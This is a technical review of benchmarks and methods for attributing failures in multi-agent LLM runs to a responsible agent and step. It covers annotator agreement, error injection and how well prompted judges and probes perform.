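Researchers score attribution methods against labels that people assign by reading traces. If careful readers would often choose different labels, a low score may reflect unreliable labels as much as a weak method.

### Labelling 184 failures

Zhang and colleagues assembled 184 failed runs into a benchmark called Who&When, which three experts in AI agents labelled in three rounds. First, the experts divided the logs equally, about 61 each. For every log, the expert named one agent and one step, gave a reason in plain language, and marked the label as certain or uncertain. Next, the experts discussed the uncertain labels until all three agreed. Finally, each expert checked another's labels for consistency, and the group discussed and relabelled any that looked wrong.

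For a single log, the annotator has to work out what each agent was trying to do and whether each action helped or misled the team. If an agent used a browser, the annotator also opens each page in its history, because the log may not show whether the page lacked the information or the agent overlooked it. In the museum run, the annotator would open the searcher's source to see whether it listed a figure for 2023. Web pages change, so an annotator who checks weeks later may not see what the agent saw.

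The written guidelines leave a lot to judgement. Annotators must "allow for some subjectivity" and name an agent even if none made an obvious mistake. They pick the agent with the most serious mistake but label that agent's first mistake, which may be a different one. For example, if a browsing agent clicks the wrong link at step 4, recovers, and misreads the crucial table at step 40, the label is step 4 under a literal reading of the guidelines.

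The three experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours labelling the logs, or about 27 minutes per log. Each marked between 15 and 30 per cent of their labels as uncertain. Ma and colleagues, who later reviewed some of the labels for their debugging method, DoVer, report that the experts disagreed about 20 per cent of the time on average when they voted on one another's uncertain labels before discussing them.

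The 20 per cent figure covers only labels that an expert had doubted. Only one expert read each log in the first round, so nobody measured how often two experts would independently choose the same step across all 184 logs. The labels marked as certain got a second reader only at the final check, and that reader could see the first expert's answer.

### How often annotators agree

Later studies measured agreement more directly.

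| Runs | What annotators judged | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceElephant, mostly multi-agent | Responsible agent | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.72 |
| | Decisive step | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.64 |
| τ²-Bench, single agent | Decisive step | Fleiss' kappa | 0.91 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, single agent | Decisive step | Fleiss' kappa | 0.67 |
| 50 runs from Who&When and another benchmark | Whether a step contains an error | Fleiss' kappa | 0.54 |
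| | What became of the error | Fleiss' kappa | 0.38 |
| Three multi-agent frameworks | Earliest actionable event | All three annotators agree | 73.9% |

Chen and colleagues labelled TraceElephant in much the same three rounds as Who&When, but calculated agreement on the labels from before the discussion. Krippendorff's alpha is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where, in its simplest form, $D_o$ is the share of pairs of labels that disagree and $D_e$ is the share that would disagree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0. If random pairs of step labels would disagree 95 per cent of the time, an alpha of 0.64 means that real pairs disagreed about 34 per cent of the time. Krippendorff's usual advice is to draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8, and the step labels fall just short of that. It is also unclear how many traces the figures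 cover. Alpha needs at least two labels per trace, but Chen and colleagues describe dividing the traces among the annotators.

*TRAJDEBUG* uses Fleiss' kappa, which extends the kappa described earlier to three or more annotators by averaging over pairs of annotators. Kappa was 0.91 for customer-service runs, which averaged 29 steps, and 0.67 for software runs, which averaged 120. Each run had only one agent, so annotators never had to choose between agents.

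The procedure probably raised both figures. Before choosing, annotators saw the answers of three language models and details of the failure, such as which software tests had failed. No model matched the final labels more than 77 per cent of the time, so the annotators weren't simply copying one of them. But three people who see the same suggestions will probably agree more often than they would without them.

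The software figure also excludes 24 of the 110 labelled runs, in which no two annotators chose the same step. Pairs of annotators agreed 66.7 per cent of the time on the remaining 86 runs. Including the excluded runs lowers this to about 52 per cent.

The two lowest figures in the table come from a smaller exercise for the same paper. Three annotators marked every error in 50 failed runs, then judged whether each non-critical error was repaired, persisted or did no harm. They agreed least on this second judgment, which is a problem for attribution because an error is decisive only if it still matters at the end of the run.

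Agreement also depends on the question annotators are asked. Luan and colleagues trained theirs on worked examples, then asked them for the earliest event in the trace that the evidence supported and a developer could act on. At least two of the three annotators chose the same event in 95.9 per cent of 536 multi-agent failures. The results work out to about 81 per cent agreement between pairs of annotators. The runs differ too much from those in the other studies for a strict comparison, but people may find it easier to agree on where a repair could start than on what decided the outcome.

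### Reviewing the Who&When labels

In the DoVer review, Ma and colleagues doubted 14 of 29 Who&When labels, mostly because of the repeated attempts and shared faults described earlier. In seven of the 14, they also found no clear error at the labelled step.

One of these seven labels places the failure at step 24, where an agent apparently didn't realise it could click some tabs. If that was the mistake, the agent had already made it at steps 12, 16 and 20. Another label places the failure at step 3, but the reviewers saw the first likely error at step 24, when the team couldn't open a PDF. Later in that run, the Orchestrator asked the FileSurfer to open a paper that nobody had downloaded, and the FileSurfer tried a file path it had made up. Either agent could reasonably be blamed for that exchange.

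Of the 15 labels that the reviewers accepted, five mark a step at which a content filter blocked the call to the language model. People can easily agree on where such a run failed, but these labels don't identify a mistake in any agent's reasoning.

Doubtful labels can make judges look worse. GPT-5 named the labelled step in 53 per cent of attempts on cases whose labels Ma and colleagues accepted and 7 per cent on cases whose labels they doubted. For GPT-4o, the figures were 44 and 24 per cent. Both groups of cases are small, and Ma and colleagues compared the labels with the models' answers while looking for the cause of the low scores, so they may have been more likely to doubt a label when the models had given a different answer.

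### Keeping the disagreements

MP-Bench, which In and colleagues released in March 2026, was built to record annotators' disagreements instead of resolving them. The researchers recruited three annotators through the freelance platform Upwork. Candidates explained in an interview what failure attribution involves and how they would approach a log. They then labelled several test logs, which the researchers checked for correctness, consistency and clear reasoning. The three who passed had between five and more than ten years of experience in AI.

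Each annotator reviewed all 289 logs alone. Of these, 169 came from Magentic-One and averaged 33 steps, while 120 came from automatically assembled teams and averaged 8. For every step they marked as a failure, annotators wrote why it was wrong and what the agent should have done. The work took 346 hours, or about 72 minutes per log.

All three annotators marked only 16.2 per cent of the steps that at least one of them marked. Exactly two marked 27.8 per cent, and only one annotator marked each of the remaining 56.1 per cent. On average, two annotators both marked only about 31 per cent of the steps that either marked.

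In and colleagues take this as evidence that a failure can have several legitimate explanations. But much of the disagreement may come simply from their instructions to annotators. They call the marked steps "failure-inducing", but annotators had to judge whether each action was correct and mark every repetition of an error, not judge whether the error affected the result. Two annotators who agree about why a run failed could therefore still differ over whether to mark a wasted click.

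#### Scoring a ranked list

MP-Bench ranks the marked steps by how many annotators marked them. A judge reads each log several times, normally three, and the steps that it names most often go to the top of its own list. The score compares the lists using normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), a measure from research on search engines:

$$\text{DCG@}K = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{r_i}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad \text{nDCG@}K = \frac{\text{DCG@}K}{\text{best possible DCG@}K}.$$

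Here $r_i$ reflects how many annotators marked the step that the judge ranked in position $i$, and $K$ is the number of positions counted. Steps lower on the judge's list contribute less.

Suppose three annotators mark step 1 of the museum trace, two mark step 3 and one marks step 4. A judge ranks step 3 first, then step 1, then step 4. If $r_i$ is the number of annotators who marked the step, the judge gets 2 + 3/1.58 + 1/2 = 4.39. The best order would get 4.76, so the judge's score is 4.39/4.76 = 0.92. If step 1 were the only accepted answer, a judge that named step 3 would score zero.

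A second version replaces $r_i$ with $2^{r_i}-1$, which gives much more weight to steps that every annotator marked. On this version, computed over the top five positions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the Magentic-One logs and 0.79 on the shorter ones. Random lists scored 0.13 and 0.31. In and colleagues conclude that judges did badly on Who&When because the benchmark assumes a single right answer, not because the models lacked ability. Their evidence does not establish this, because MP-Bench also used newer models and asked them to list every error instead of choosing the decisive one, and either change could have raised the scores.

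The choice of formula also changes how the judges rank. On the Magentic-One logs, o3-mini came second of six models and GPT-5.1 fifth by the top-five score just described. When the simpler formula is applied to the whole list, the two swap places. Probably o3-mini is better at putting the errors that everyone noticed near the top, while GPT-5.1 finds more of the other errors.

GPT-5.1 also graded the judges' written reasons and their suggested corrections by comparing them with the annotators'. Using different models to grade and to combine the annotators' comments changed the scores but barely changed the ranking.

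In and colleagues treat differences between repeated runs of one model as different perspectives, but a model that was guessing would also give different answers across runs. Their results from mixing models are more persuasive. Three different models, run once each, scored up to 0.50 on the Magentic-One logs, higher than any of the models scored when run three times by itself.

### Noise, or several right answers?

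Some disagreement comes from missing information. Chen and colleagues estimate that a developer couldn't reliably attribute the failure in at least 21 per cent of Who&When cases, because the logs contain only outputs. In one such case, they re-ran the system to restore the missing inputs, which largely resolved the ambiguity. But even with full traces, their own annotators often disagreed about which step was responsible.

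Discussion presumably resolves other disagreements, such as those that arise because one annotator overlooked a message. The Who&When experts always reached consensus, but the procedure required them to continue until they did, so their consensus is only weak evidence that their disagreements were noise. They may also have settled some disagreements in favor of whoever was most persuasive.

A better test would give the same logs to a second panel. If disagreement is mostly noise, both panels should settle on the same labels. The DoVer review comes closest to this test, and its reviewers doubted nearly half of the labels, which suggests that the disagreement isn't mostly noise. However, the review covered only 29 runs, and the reviewers were arguing for a method that doesn't rely on such labels. MP-Bench can't show whether disagreement is mostly noise because its annotators worked independently,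 and they might have accepted many of each other's marks if they had discussed them.

I think each explanation is right for a different part of the problem. Whether the searcher's source listed a figure for 2023 is a question of fact, which annotators can answer by looking again. But whether the orchestrator's omission or the analyst's carelessness decided the museum run depends on the definition of a decisive error, so annotators can only settle it by choosing a definition.

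### What a consensus label hides

A consensus label doesn't show whether three experts agreed immediately or two of them gave in after a long argument. Suppose the museum's annotators were split between the orchestrator and the analyst before settling on the orchestrator. A judge that names the analyst then scores zero, the same as a judge that names the searcher, which no annotator had blamed. The label also doesn't show when the annotators saw no obvious mistake but had to name an agent anyway.

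Without the original labels, it is also hard to know what a good score would be. If two experts working alone choose the same step only two thirds of the time, a judge that matches the final label 65 per cent of the time may be nearly as good as an expert.

Publishing the annotators' original labels would solve much of this with little extra work. Luan and colleagues release the choices of all three annotators along with the final choice, made by a fourth annotator who could overrule them. This lets researchers score a judge separately on the runs where the annotators agreed from the start.

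## How are benchmarks for locating the failing agent and step built?

Researchers can get the labelled failures they need to score attribution methods in two ways. They can collect natural failures, which agents produced themselves, and ask people to label them. Or they can take a successful run and inject an error at a step they choose.

Natural failures contain the mistakes that agents actually make, often several in one run. But labelling them takes many hours, and careful experts still disagree about many of the labels. Injecting errors avoids much of this work and disagreement, because researchers know where each error was put, and a program can repeat the procedure thousands of times. The resulting failures may be unrealistic, though, since the researchers decide what goes wrong and a language model often writes the faulty message. *CatchBench* (2026), which compares methods for catching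 agent failures, ranks them by how well they locate errors in natural failures and uses injected failures to isolate particular kinds of fault.

### Collecting natural failures

Zhang and colleagues released Who&When, the first benchmark for this task, in 2025. It contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 systems. Of these logs, 126 come from teams of agents that a program assembled automatically, and 58 come from Magentic-One. The count of 127 presumably treats each assembled team as a separate system. The questions come from GAIA and from AssistantBench, a set of realistic, time-consuming web tasks.

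The Magentic-One logs are much longer than the others, so it makes sense to score the two groups separately. In *ReCast*, a paper by Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) about training a model to trace failures, picking steps at random found the labelled step about 16 per cent of the time for the assembled teams and 6 per cent for Magentic-One. *CatchBench* leaves out the Magentic-One logs because their format and length make them a distinct population. There are only 58 Magentic-One logs, so each counts for 1.7 percentage points, and a difference of two logs can separate two methods by more than 3 points.

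*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,140 natural failures whose logs average 156 steps, compared with 22 in Who&When. The tasks include software repair, command-line work, customer service and web browsing, but 60 per cent of the runs come from a single travel-planning benchmark. In half of the runs, at least 48 steps follow the labelled error. In one run, an agent treated a nightly hotel price as the total for two nights. A later check corrected the food and activity budget, but the hotel price stayed wrong to the end.

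Twenty-two graduate students labelled these runs. When two students labelled the same run, they chose the same step only 40.3 per cent of the time, and in 38.1 per cent of pairs they chose steps more than 20 apart. Two experts then reviewed the disagreements, and the researchers discarded 60 of 1,200 runs because the cause remained ambiguous or the label was invalid or poorly supported. Long logs apparently make the task harder for annotators as well as for the judge.

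Under the labelling rule, an instruction gets the label if it already contains the decisive error and the recipient simply carries it out, as with the orchestrator's request in the museum trace. Annotators chose the agent separately from the step, so the agent they chose may not be the one that acted at the labelled step. A method that finds the right step and reads the agent's name from the log can therefore still name the wrong agent.

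Five existing methods, all using DeepSeek V4 Flash, found the exact failing step in 3 to 13 per cent of LongRCA runs and 30 to 36 per cent of Who&When runs. The benchmarks also differ in their tasks and agent teams, so Zhang, Feng and colleagues don't attribute the whole gap to run length.

### How much hidden inputs matter

Who&When records what agents wrote but not what they received, while TraceElephant, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, records both. A small program between the agents and the language model copies every request and reply, without changing the agents. Each trace also includes the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's code and design documents. It comes with a runnable copy of the system, so a researcher can restart a run and test the effect of changing a step.

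Chen and colleagues ran three systems a total of 380 times, and 220 of the runs failed. On GAIA and AssistantBench, Captain-Agent, which assembles a team for each task, had 85 failures and Magentic-One had 91. The other 44 failures came from SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software. For SWE-Agent, the label names a component, such as planning or tool use, instead of an agent.

One study measured the value of a full trace by hiding parts of it from a judge that could search the log and knew the correct answer to the task.

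| What the judge could see | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No information about the system's set-up | 57% | 23% |
| No agent inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

The bottom row is closest to Who&When. Chen and colleagues describe the rise in step accuracy from 17 to 30 per cent as a 76 per cent improvement. Agent accuracy improves by only 22 per cent, so they conclude that finding the step depends more on full information than finding the agent does. In percentage points, however, the gains are almost the same, at 13 for the step and 12 for the agent.

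The inputs and the set-up information help most together. The set-up information adds 7 points to step accuracy when the judge is also given the inputs, but only 2 when it isn't. This makes sense because a judge needs both to tell whether an agent failed despite having the information for its job or because it lacked that information.

The annotators worked from full traces, so a judge with a partial trace may sometimes choose a reasonable step that differs from the label. This risk matters to developers who keep only the agents' messages. But even with the full trace, the judge missed the labelled step in 70 per cent of runs, so missing inputs aren't the main reason for low scores.

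### Breaking a successful run

Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Who&When Pro*, avoid most of the labelling work by creating failures in five stages:

1. They run an agent system on a task and keep a successful run.
2. They choose a step and replay everything before it exactly.
3. They inject an error at that step.
4. They let the system continue from there.
5. They keep the new run only if it fails.

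The exact replay matters because agents that restarted the task would write different messages and might make their own mistakes before the injected one.

Suppose the museum team had answered correctly, with 400,000 visitors and €4 million in revenue. To inject an arithmetic error, the researchers would replay the orchestrator's request and the searcher's reply word for word, then replace the analyst's message with one that gives €40 million. If the verifier caught the mistake and the team still submitted €4 million, the researchers would discard the run. If the team submitted €40 million, the researchers would keep the run and label it "analyst, step 3, numerical error".

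This procedure produced 12,326 failed single-agent and multi-agent runs involving text, images and video, based on tasks from 26 existing benchmarks. The runs are short, averaging 7.5 steps, and people reviewed only 100 of them, according to the comparison by Zhang, Feng and colleagues.

The label gives the agent, the step and the type of error. In one run from a simulated household, an agent had to put a phone in a desk, and the label gives step 6 and a code from the reasoning category. It names no agent because there was only one. The paper counts 18 types of error, while the dataset card lists 17 in six categories:

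| Category | Types of error |
|---|---|
| Perception | Misidentifying something in an image, misjudging where it is |
| Reasoning | Hallucination, faulty reasoning, numerical error, misunderstanding the task |
| Planning | Ineffective plan, drifting from the goal |
| Action | Wrong tool parameters, wrong output format, stopping early, repetitive looping |
| Verification | Losing context, inadequate checking |
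| Coordination | Faulty delegation, failed communication, over-reliance on other agents |

The coordination errors can occur only in teams, and the card keeps them separate from an individual agent's reasoning errors.

### What an injected label guarantees

The labels that Liu, Xi and colleagues call "golden" depend on a definition, just as human labels do. The original run succeeded, which is good evidence that getting the chosen step right could lead to success, so the labels fit the earliest-correction rule. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, the museum run with the injected arithmetic error would have a different label. The verifier is instructed to check arithmetic, so the run was still recoverable until the verifier approved €40 million, and the decisive error would be the verifier's at step 4. Discarding every run in which a later agent catches the error makes this conflict more common,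 because in each remaining run the error got past whatever checks the team had.

A run can also fail by chance after a harmless error is injected. Suppose, for illustration, that a system fails 20 per cent of the time from the chosen step without an injected error. The researchers inject 1,000 errors, of which half are harmless and half cause failure 90 per cent of the time. If they keep only the failed runs, they will have 100 with harmless errors and 450 with harmful ones. About 18 per cent of the runs in the benchmark would then be labelled with a step that had no effect. Continuing each run several times, with and without the error, would expose many of these cases.

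The number of runs can be misleading too. Researchers may inject several errors after the same successful opening, and a judge that understands one of the resulting runs will probably do better on the others. *CatchBench* excludes Who&When Pro partly because its released data doesn't identify which runs share an opening, so nobody can allow for this. If each successful run supplies $m$ failures, and a judge's results on them have a correlation of $\rho$, then $N$ failures carry about as much information as

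$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ten failures per successful run and a correlation of 0.3, both invented figures, 12,326 runs would be worth about 3,300. That is still far more than Who&When has.

Runs with injected errors may also contain accidental clues. In the runs of ALFAgent, one of the frameworks in Who&When Pro, the place where the agent's written reasoning stops reveals the label. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that even a small judge trained on these labels scored at least 99.7 per cent. Such judges lost between 31 and 99 points when the researchers extended the reasoning past that place.

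### Results on Who&When Pro

Jin and colleagues tested three models from 2026 on 1,251 of the text runs. In one condition, the judge read the whole log at once and named a step. In the other, it went through the log step by step, looking for the error.

| Model | Whole log at once | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21.1% | 60.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26.0% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.3% | 63.6% |

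A step picked at random was correct 25.7 per cent of the time, so two of the three models did no better than chance when they read the whole log at once. That is surprising for logs this short. The scores alone don't show whether the models misunderstood the runs, blamed a later consequence of the error or miscounted the steps.

Much of the large gain from reading step by step probably comes from how the benchmark is built. Everything before the injected error comes from a run that succeeded, so the first clear mistake a judge finds is usually the labelled one. Natural failures often contain earlier mistakes that did no lasting harm, and a judge that stops at the first mistake will blame one of those.

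The same paper's results on other benchmarks fit this explanation. Reading step by step added 24 to 39 points on Who&When Pro and AFTraj-2K, both of which contain injected errors, but only 1 to 19 points on the natural failures in Who&When and TraceElephant. The benchmarks differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't conclusive. Still, a judge that finds 60 per cent of injected errors may do much worse on a developer's own failed runs.

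### Several faulty agents, and a mixture of sources

Who&When Pro injects one error per run, so it can't test whether a method detects shared responsibility. *Aegis* (2025) labels each failure with the agents and types of error that led to it, so a label can include several agents. Its pipeline starts with successful multi-agent runs, makes several faulty versions of each, and keeps those that fail as intended. The starting runs are deterministic, meaning they should turn out the same way when repeated, so the faulty versions are less likely to have failed by chance. The labels don't include steps, so a developer would still have to find where in the run each agent went wrong.

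*AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines injected and natural failures in AFTraj-2K, a collection of about 2,300 runs on coding, mathematics and tool-use tasks. Its purpose is to train a model to watch a run as it happens and raise an alarm at the decisive error. The collection includes successful runs so that the model also learns when not to raise one.

Because successful runs can contain errors, the researchers kept a successful run only if its answer matched the reference, all its tool calls were valid, and a language model judged that every step served its stated goal. They injected errors into some of these runs, at a random step other than the first or last, and let the agents continue. As in Who&When Pro, they discarded runs in which the agents recovered.

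Language models annotated the natural failures, work that humans do elsewhere. In each of several calls, a model proposed the agent and step responsible for the failure. Several more calls then checked every proposal against four conditions: the error exists, it is substantial, it decided the outcome, and no decisive error came earlier. A proposal was accepted only if more than half of the checking calls found that it met all four conditions.

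This procedure is cheap and stricter than a simple majority vote, but the labelling models may all make the same mistakes, and a judge that also makes them would then score well. The procedure also drops failures for which no proposal gets enough support, and developers may need the most help with those.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also give a formula for the decisive error that doesn't quite match their definition. It selects the earliest step at which some correct action would allow the run to succeed. But if a run starts well and goes wrong later, the correct action the agent took at the first step already meets that condition, so the formula, taken literally, would often select the first step. The labels avoid this because the researchers either use the step where they injected an error or require the checking models to confirm that the step contains one. In the 163 failed runs on which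 Jin and colleagues tested their methods, the labelled error was never at the first step.

### The benchmarks compared

Zhang, Feng and colleagues compiled the average lengths below but give none for TraceElephant, Aegis or AFTraj-2K. They caution that benchmarks divide runs into steps differently, so the averages are only a rough guide to difficulty.

| Benchmark | Source of failures | Label | Number of runs | Average steps | Agents | Trace |
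|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Natural | Agent, step, reason | 184 | 22.2 | Multi-agent | Partial: outputs only |
| TraceElephant | Natural | Agent or component, step | 220 | – | Mostly multi-agent | Full: inputs, outputs and set-up |
| Who&When Pro | Injected | Agent, step, error type | 12,326 | 7.5 | Both | The task and the agents' complete run |
| Aegis | Injected | Set of agents, error types | Several per successful run | – | Multi-agent | Log of the altered run |
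| AFTraj-2K | Injected and natural | Agent, step | About 2,300, including successes | – | Multi-agent | Partial: actions and their visible content |
| LongRCA Bench | Natural | Agent, step, reason | 1,140 | 156.3 | Multi-agent | Complete history, with instructions between agents where logged |

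## How accurately do language models find the failing step by reading the log?

The automatic attribution method that takes the least work is to give a language model the log and ask it which agent went wrong and at which step, because a developer doesn't have to re-run the system or train a model. Accuracy varies widely with how the model reads the log, and probably also with how the steps are numbered.

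### Three ways to read a log

Zhang and colleagues tested three procedures on their Who&When benchmark.

- **Whole log at once.** The judge gets the user's question and the complete log. In one reply, it names an agent and a step and gives a reason. It has to answer even if it sees no obvious mistake.
- **Step by step.** The judge gets the question and step 1, and decides whether that step contains an error that could hinder the task. If not, it gets steps 1 and 2 and judges step 2, and so on. The first step it objects to becomes the answer. If it never objects, there is no answer.
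- **Binary search.** The judge decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step remains.

In the museum trace, a step-by-step judge would find the orchestrator's error only if it flagged the request for "the latest visitor figure" before seeing what followed. Because the judge is prompted not to be "overly critical", it might well not flag the request and instead stop at step 2, where the searcher returns a figure for 2024. In binary search, if the judge first chooses steps 4 and 5, it can never return to step 1 and can no longer see where the 500,000 came from.

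The costs also differ. Suppose a log has $n$ steps of $T$ tokens each, a token being a word or part of a word. Ignoring the instructions, reading the whole log takes $nT$ tokens and binary search takes less than $2nT$. A step-by-step search that stops at step $k$ takes

$$T\,\frac{k(k+1)}{2},$$

because the judge rereads all the earlier steps each time. For 50 steps of 400 tokens, the whole log takes 20,000 tokens and binary search under 40,000, while a step-by-step search that stops at step 30 takes 186,000.

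### What GPT-4o achieved in 2025

Zhang and colleagues mainly used GPT-4o. They ran it both with and without giving it the right answer to the task, on the benchmark's 126 short logs (5 to 10 steps) and its 58 Magentic-One logs, most of which are much longer.

| Procedure | Steps: short logs, answer given | Steps: short logs, no answer | Steps: long logs, answer given | Steps: long logs, no answer | Steps: average | Agents: average |
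|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 19.1% | 4.2% | 4.2% | 11.6% | 20.6% |
| Whole log at once | 12.5% | 13.5% | 5.3% | 3.5% | 8.7% | 53.5% |
| Step by step | 25.5% | 15.3% | 7.0% | 8.8% | 14.2% | 32.1% |
| Binary search | 24.0% | 16.6% | 6.9% | 6.9% | 13.6% | 40.5% |

The accuracies in the paper's abstract, 53.5 per cent for agents and 14.2 per cent for steps, come from two different methods, reading the whole log and going step by step. The abstract attributes both to "the best method", and later papers often repeat them as a pair. Each figure is also an average over the four settings, so the 58 long logs together count as much as the 126 short ones.

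Reading the whole log found the failing step less often than the paper's random guess did. However, the paper's figure of 19.1 per cent for guessing on the short logs looks too high. These logs average just under nine steps, so picking a step uniformly at random would be right about 12 per cent of the time. Reading the whole log was about as accurate as that. The paper also reports that every procedure beat chance at finding the agent, but going step by step through the short logs without the answer found the agent in 26.0 per cent of runs, against 29.1 per cent for guessing.

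Having the right answer clearly helped on short logs, raising step accuracy by 10 points for the step-by-step search and 7 points for the binary search. On long logs it made little difference, and the step-by-step search did slightly worse with it. The paper's table therefore doesn't support its claim that the right answer helped in every case. Knowing that the revenue should be €4 million quickly makes the museum's 500,000 visitors look wrong, but in a log of 100 steps it may be hard to tell which of many intermediate results the answer contradicts.

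All three procedures did worse on longer logs. Among logs of 93 to 130 steps, they found almost no exact steps.

Reading the whole log does best when near misses count as correct. On the long logs, this method placed 43.1 per cent of its answers within five steps of the label, compared with 33.6 per cent for reading step by step and 36.2 per cent for binary search. A developer could use an answer that close to decide where to start reading. The test is generous, though, because an eleven-step window can cover the whole of the shortest Magentic-One logs.

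Zhang and colleagues also combined two procedures by having GPT-4o read the whole log to name an agent, then go step by step through only that agent's actions. This raised step accuracy on the long logs to 12.3 per cent, while agent accuracy stayed at 57.0 per cent, the same as with whole-log reading alone. The combined procedure used about 149,000 tokens per log, nearly nine times as many as reading the log once.

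Models that reason at length before answering didn't solve the problem in 2025. OpenAI's o1 found 13.8 per cent of the failing steps in the long logs when it read them step by step, and DeepSeek R1 found 6.9 per cent, slightly fewer than GPT-4o. Asking for a reason helped. On short logs, leaving that request out of the prompt lowered agent accuracy by 7.4 points for the whole-log procedure and step accuracy by 4.4 points for the step-by-step procedure.

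According to the paper, the procedures are more promising for totals over many runs. All three correctly identified the WebSurfer as the Magentic-One agent most often responsible for failures, even though they were often wrong about individual runs. This is weak evidence, because a method that blamed the WebSurfer every time would have reached the same result.

### Newer models

In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues reported much better results from directly prompted models.

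| Model | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The best models now find the labelled step in about half of short logs and over a third of long ones. Their ranking means little because the test set appears to be small. The percentages fit 63 short and 28 long logs, so Opus 4.8 beat Opus 5 on the long logs by only one log. Its score of 39.3 per cent is 11 of 28, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 24 to 58 per cent. The test may also have been easier than the full benchmark, because Zheng and colleagues report an average of 29 steps for their long logs, while all 58 Magentic-One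 logs average about 52.

*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on the full benchmark, with access to the right answers. With the original whole-log prompt, it found 39.7 per cent of failing steps on short logs. On long logs it found only 3.4 per cent (2 of 58 runs), no better than GPT-4o. With A2P ("abduct, act, predict"), a prompt that guides the model through causal reasoning in one pass, it found 50.0 per cent on short logs and 29.3 per cent on long ones.

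### Wrong step, or wrong number?

The same model can find 29 per cent of failing steps with one prompt and 3 per cent with another, so the low score probably doesn't come from an inability to understand the logs. A likely cause is that the original whole-log prompt leaves the steps unnumbered and tells the judge to count them from zero. A judge could then identify the right message but report the wrong number.

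Several later results fit this explanation. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave all 184 logs to three models from 2026. When the models read the whole log at once, they named the exact step in 15 to 18 per cent of runs but came within one step in 46 to 47 per cent. Some near misses are luck, since a random guess in a nine-step log would come within one step up to a third of the time. But for the paper's own method, accepting near misses added only 4 to 7 percentage points.

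As a control, Luo and colleagues gave two models the full text of every agent's steps but used their own prompt. Step accuracy over all 184 logs was 37 and 39 per cent, compared with 17 and 10 per cent for the original whole-log prompt.

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) avoided counting by using Jev, a model that assigns probabilities to a list of options instead of writing text. Without the right answers, Jev found 50.0 per cent of failing steps in short logs and 24.1 per cent in long ones when it read the whole log at once. On the short logs, reading everything at once was more accurate than going step by step (39.7 per cent) or binary search (45.2 per cent), the reverse of the 2025 ranking.

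Step numbering may also explain the low whole-log scores that Jin and colleagues found on Who&When Pro, which ranged from 21 to 33 per cent. Deng and colleagues converted every prediction to the benchmark's numbering before scoring it, and models using the same procedure identified the failing step in 68 to 72 per cent of 300 runs. Deng and colleagues also used different models and a selected sample, so numbering may not account for the whole difference.

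None of these studies changed only the numbering, though that would be an easy experiment, so the original whole-log scores remain poor evidence that models can't find the failing step. Long logs are hard even with better prompts. In tests by Luo and colleagues on the much longer logs of LongRCA Bench, models found about 1 per cent of failing steps with the original whole-log prompt and 14 to 16 per cent with A2P.

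### Is the failing step encoded inside the model?

Zheng and colleagues propose that a model can also score low because its internal state contains the right step but its answer doesn't express it. They tested seven small models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

As a model reads a log, each layer represents the text as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Zheng and colleagues took the hidden state $x$ at the end of each step and trained a linear probe, which is a simple classifier, to recognise labelled failing steps:

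$$s(x) = w^\top \hat{x} + b,$$

where $\hat{x}$ is $x$ after rescaling, and $w$ and $b$ are learned from labelled logs. On a new log, the step with the highest score is the prediction.

| Step accuracy across the seven models | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three prompts for each model | 11–24% | 4–18% |
| Probe | 37–48% | 18–29% |
| Grafting | 22–38% | 11–29% |

Grafting is meant to get the information into the model's answer by using attention heads, the components that control which parts of the text influence each other. It first uses the training logs to find "locator" heads, which put the most attention on the labelled step, and "writer" heads, which contribute most to the step number in the model's answer. On a new log, up to five locator heads vote for a step, and the method adds a signal for that step's number to the writer heads before the model answers. Grafting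 improved step accuracy over the best prompt for every model on both sets of logs, though it sometimes lowered agent accuracy.

Zheng and colleagues describe the difference between probing and prompting as a "knows-but-won't-say gap". The comparison is uneven, because the probe learned from labelled logs in the same benchmark and the prompted models didn't. A hidden state also carries information about who is speaking and how far into the log the step is. If the labels tend to fall on certain agents or early in the log, a probe can use that pattern without any information about what went wrong. Grafting has the same problem. It needs no labels for a new log, but the training labels determined which heads count as locators.

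One result strengthens this worry. With grafting, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model found 28.6 per cent of the failing steps in the long logs, the same share as Claude Sonnet 5 and more than GPT-5.6 Sol. It seems likelier that the method picked up regularities in the labels than that such a small model could interpret long web-browsing runs that well.

The choice of layer could also inflate the probe scores. The researchers trained a probe at two places in every layer and gave no rule for choosing among them. With 28 test logs and a true accuracy of 20 per cent, the standard error is about 8 percentage points, so the best of dozens of probes could score well above its true accuracy.

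One control would be to train the same classifier on only the agent's name and the step's position. If this classifier scored nearly as well as the probe, there would be little reason to think that the models encode the cause of the failure. A second control would be to put a few labelled examples in the prompt, so that both methods could learn the benchmark's patterns.

### Organising the log before judging it

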